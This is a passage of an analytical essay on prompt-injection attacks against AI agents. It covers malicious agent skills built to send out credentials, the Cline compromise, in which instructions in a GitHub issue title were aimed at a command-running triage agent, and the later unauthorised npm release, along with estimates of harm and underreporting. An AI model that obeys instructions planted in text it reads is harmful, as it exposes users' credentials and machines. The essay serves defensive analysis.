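The percentages cover only the components that Ox flagged, and the magazine does not report how many there were, so they do not show what share of all agent tools contain an injection. If Ox had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, for example, and 22 of those contained injections, that would be 0.22% of the total. Snyk, which also sells security software, published a more useful figure. It scanned 3,984 skills in one public collection and confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. The figure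 does not show how many people installed a malicious skill.

In August 2026, Zenity Labs described a campaign in which attackers copied popular skills and later added instructions for agents to send out passwords and other credentials. One group of skills had 1.7 million installations. Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim, although TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, implies a known toll. The installation count does not measure unique users, and some installations probably took place before the skills became malicious. Given the scale, somebody probably lost credentials, but Zenity's figures do not establish this.

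### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its maintainers had another agent, running on Claude, sort the problem reports filed on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Rizwan (2026) concedes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that this amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands.

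The attack unfolded over seven weeks:

1. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately. As he recounts in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he got no substantive reply to this report or to several later messages.
2. On 28 January, an unknown account filed a report whose title contained instructions for the agent. It closed the report about five minutes later and renamed it "user error", according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026).
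3. On 9 February, Khan published his findings. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials an attacker could have stolen, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line program.
4. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of that program, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

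The maintainers had delegated the sorting of reports to an agent, and a stranger used text to exploit its permission to run commands. The maintainers could see only an ordinary-looking report that its author had withdrawn. People who installed the new version got a working copy of Cline plus a second agent they had not asked for. They had never used the sorting agent, so the attack affected people well beyond that agent's principals.

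*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) gives a first-hand figure of about 4,000 downloads. Likhith works for StepSecurity, whose software flagged the release. The number of computers affected may be lower, because a company's automated systems can download the same package many times. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads installed it as intended.

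Rizwan calls the impact low, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker took no user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, because it runs in the background with access to files and commands, and stays after the user removes Cline. Cline has reason to play the event down, and StepSecurity, which sells protection against such releases, has reason to play it up. Putting a powerful agent on someone's computer without consent is itself a harm, though a modest one compared with what the attacker could have published. Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter making a point.

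He is also highly confident that the attacker got in through the planted report, whereas Khan, who wrote before the 17 February release, called it only the most obvious route. In either case, the agent was one weakness among several. Cline did not respond to a warning for 39 days. The final step required only a stolen token, and a better-trained model could not have revoked it.

### From planted text to actual harm

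A count of injected texts usually overstates harm, because an agent has to read the text, follow it, and have the permission to do what it asks without any check stopping it. As a rough formula,

harmful actions = texts × readings per text × share followed × share that goes through

Suppose agents read each of 10,000 malicious web pages twice. If they follow the injected instructions 0.5% of the time, and a quarter of the resulting actions succeed, there will be 25 harmful actions. These numbers are invented, and the crude injections Google found would probably succeed less often.

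One text can also reach many agents. With the same two percentages, an email read by a million people's agents would cause 1,250 harmful actions. The overstatement is therefore much smaller for a mass mailing than for text scattered across obscure pages.

### What incident counts miss

Counts of known victims, by contrast, give only a lower bound. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release within 14 minutes because anyone can inspect packages on npm, but mailboxes are private. A hijacked mail agent becomes publicly known only if the user notices the damage, connects it to the agent rather than to a stolen password, and tells someone who makes it public. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have given the user almost nothing to notice. In an experiment with a compromised email agent, fewer than one in ten people given a general warning noticed anything wrong.

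There appears to be no confirmed public case in which a stranger's email hijacked someone's personal mail agent and harmed that person. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises three incidents highlighted by OWASP, a non-profit security group, in its review of the third quarter of 2026. In two of them, agents broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and in the third, malware spread through software packages.

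This silence is weak evidence, but it is still evidence. If each successful hijacking has a chance *q* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that *N* of them all stay hidden is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q*, the chance that a hijacking comes to light, is 1%, there is only about a 5% chance that 300 hijackings would all stay hidden. If *q* is 0.1%, the same is true of 3,000 hijackings. The absence of known victims therefore makes a very large number of past hijackings unlikely unless almost none come to light, but there could still have been hundreds or even thousands.

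The record of attacks so far is also a poor guide to next year. Much of it comes from a period when a hijacked mail agent could do less, since Claude could not send email from Gmail until August 2026. Google argues that attackers used to see little benefit in injections because AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious actions. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

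The small number of documented attacks is a fair reason to reject burdensome limits on an agent that only labels and archives mail. It is a much weaker reason when the agent can send out documents or make payments, because a user might not learn of a theft and could not reverse it if she did.

Providers could replace much of this guesswork with data, because they run the agents and can log every tool call. They could publish how many injected messages their agents read each month, how many the agents followed, and how many of the resulting actions were completed. These counts would exclude attacks that the providers' detectors missed, but they would still include the denominator that Google, Barracuda and Ox left out.
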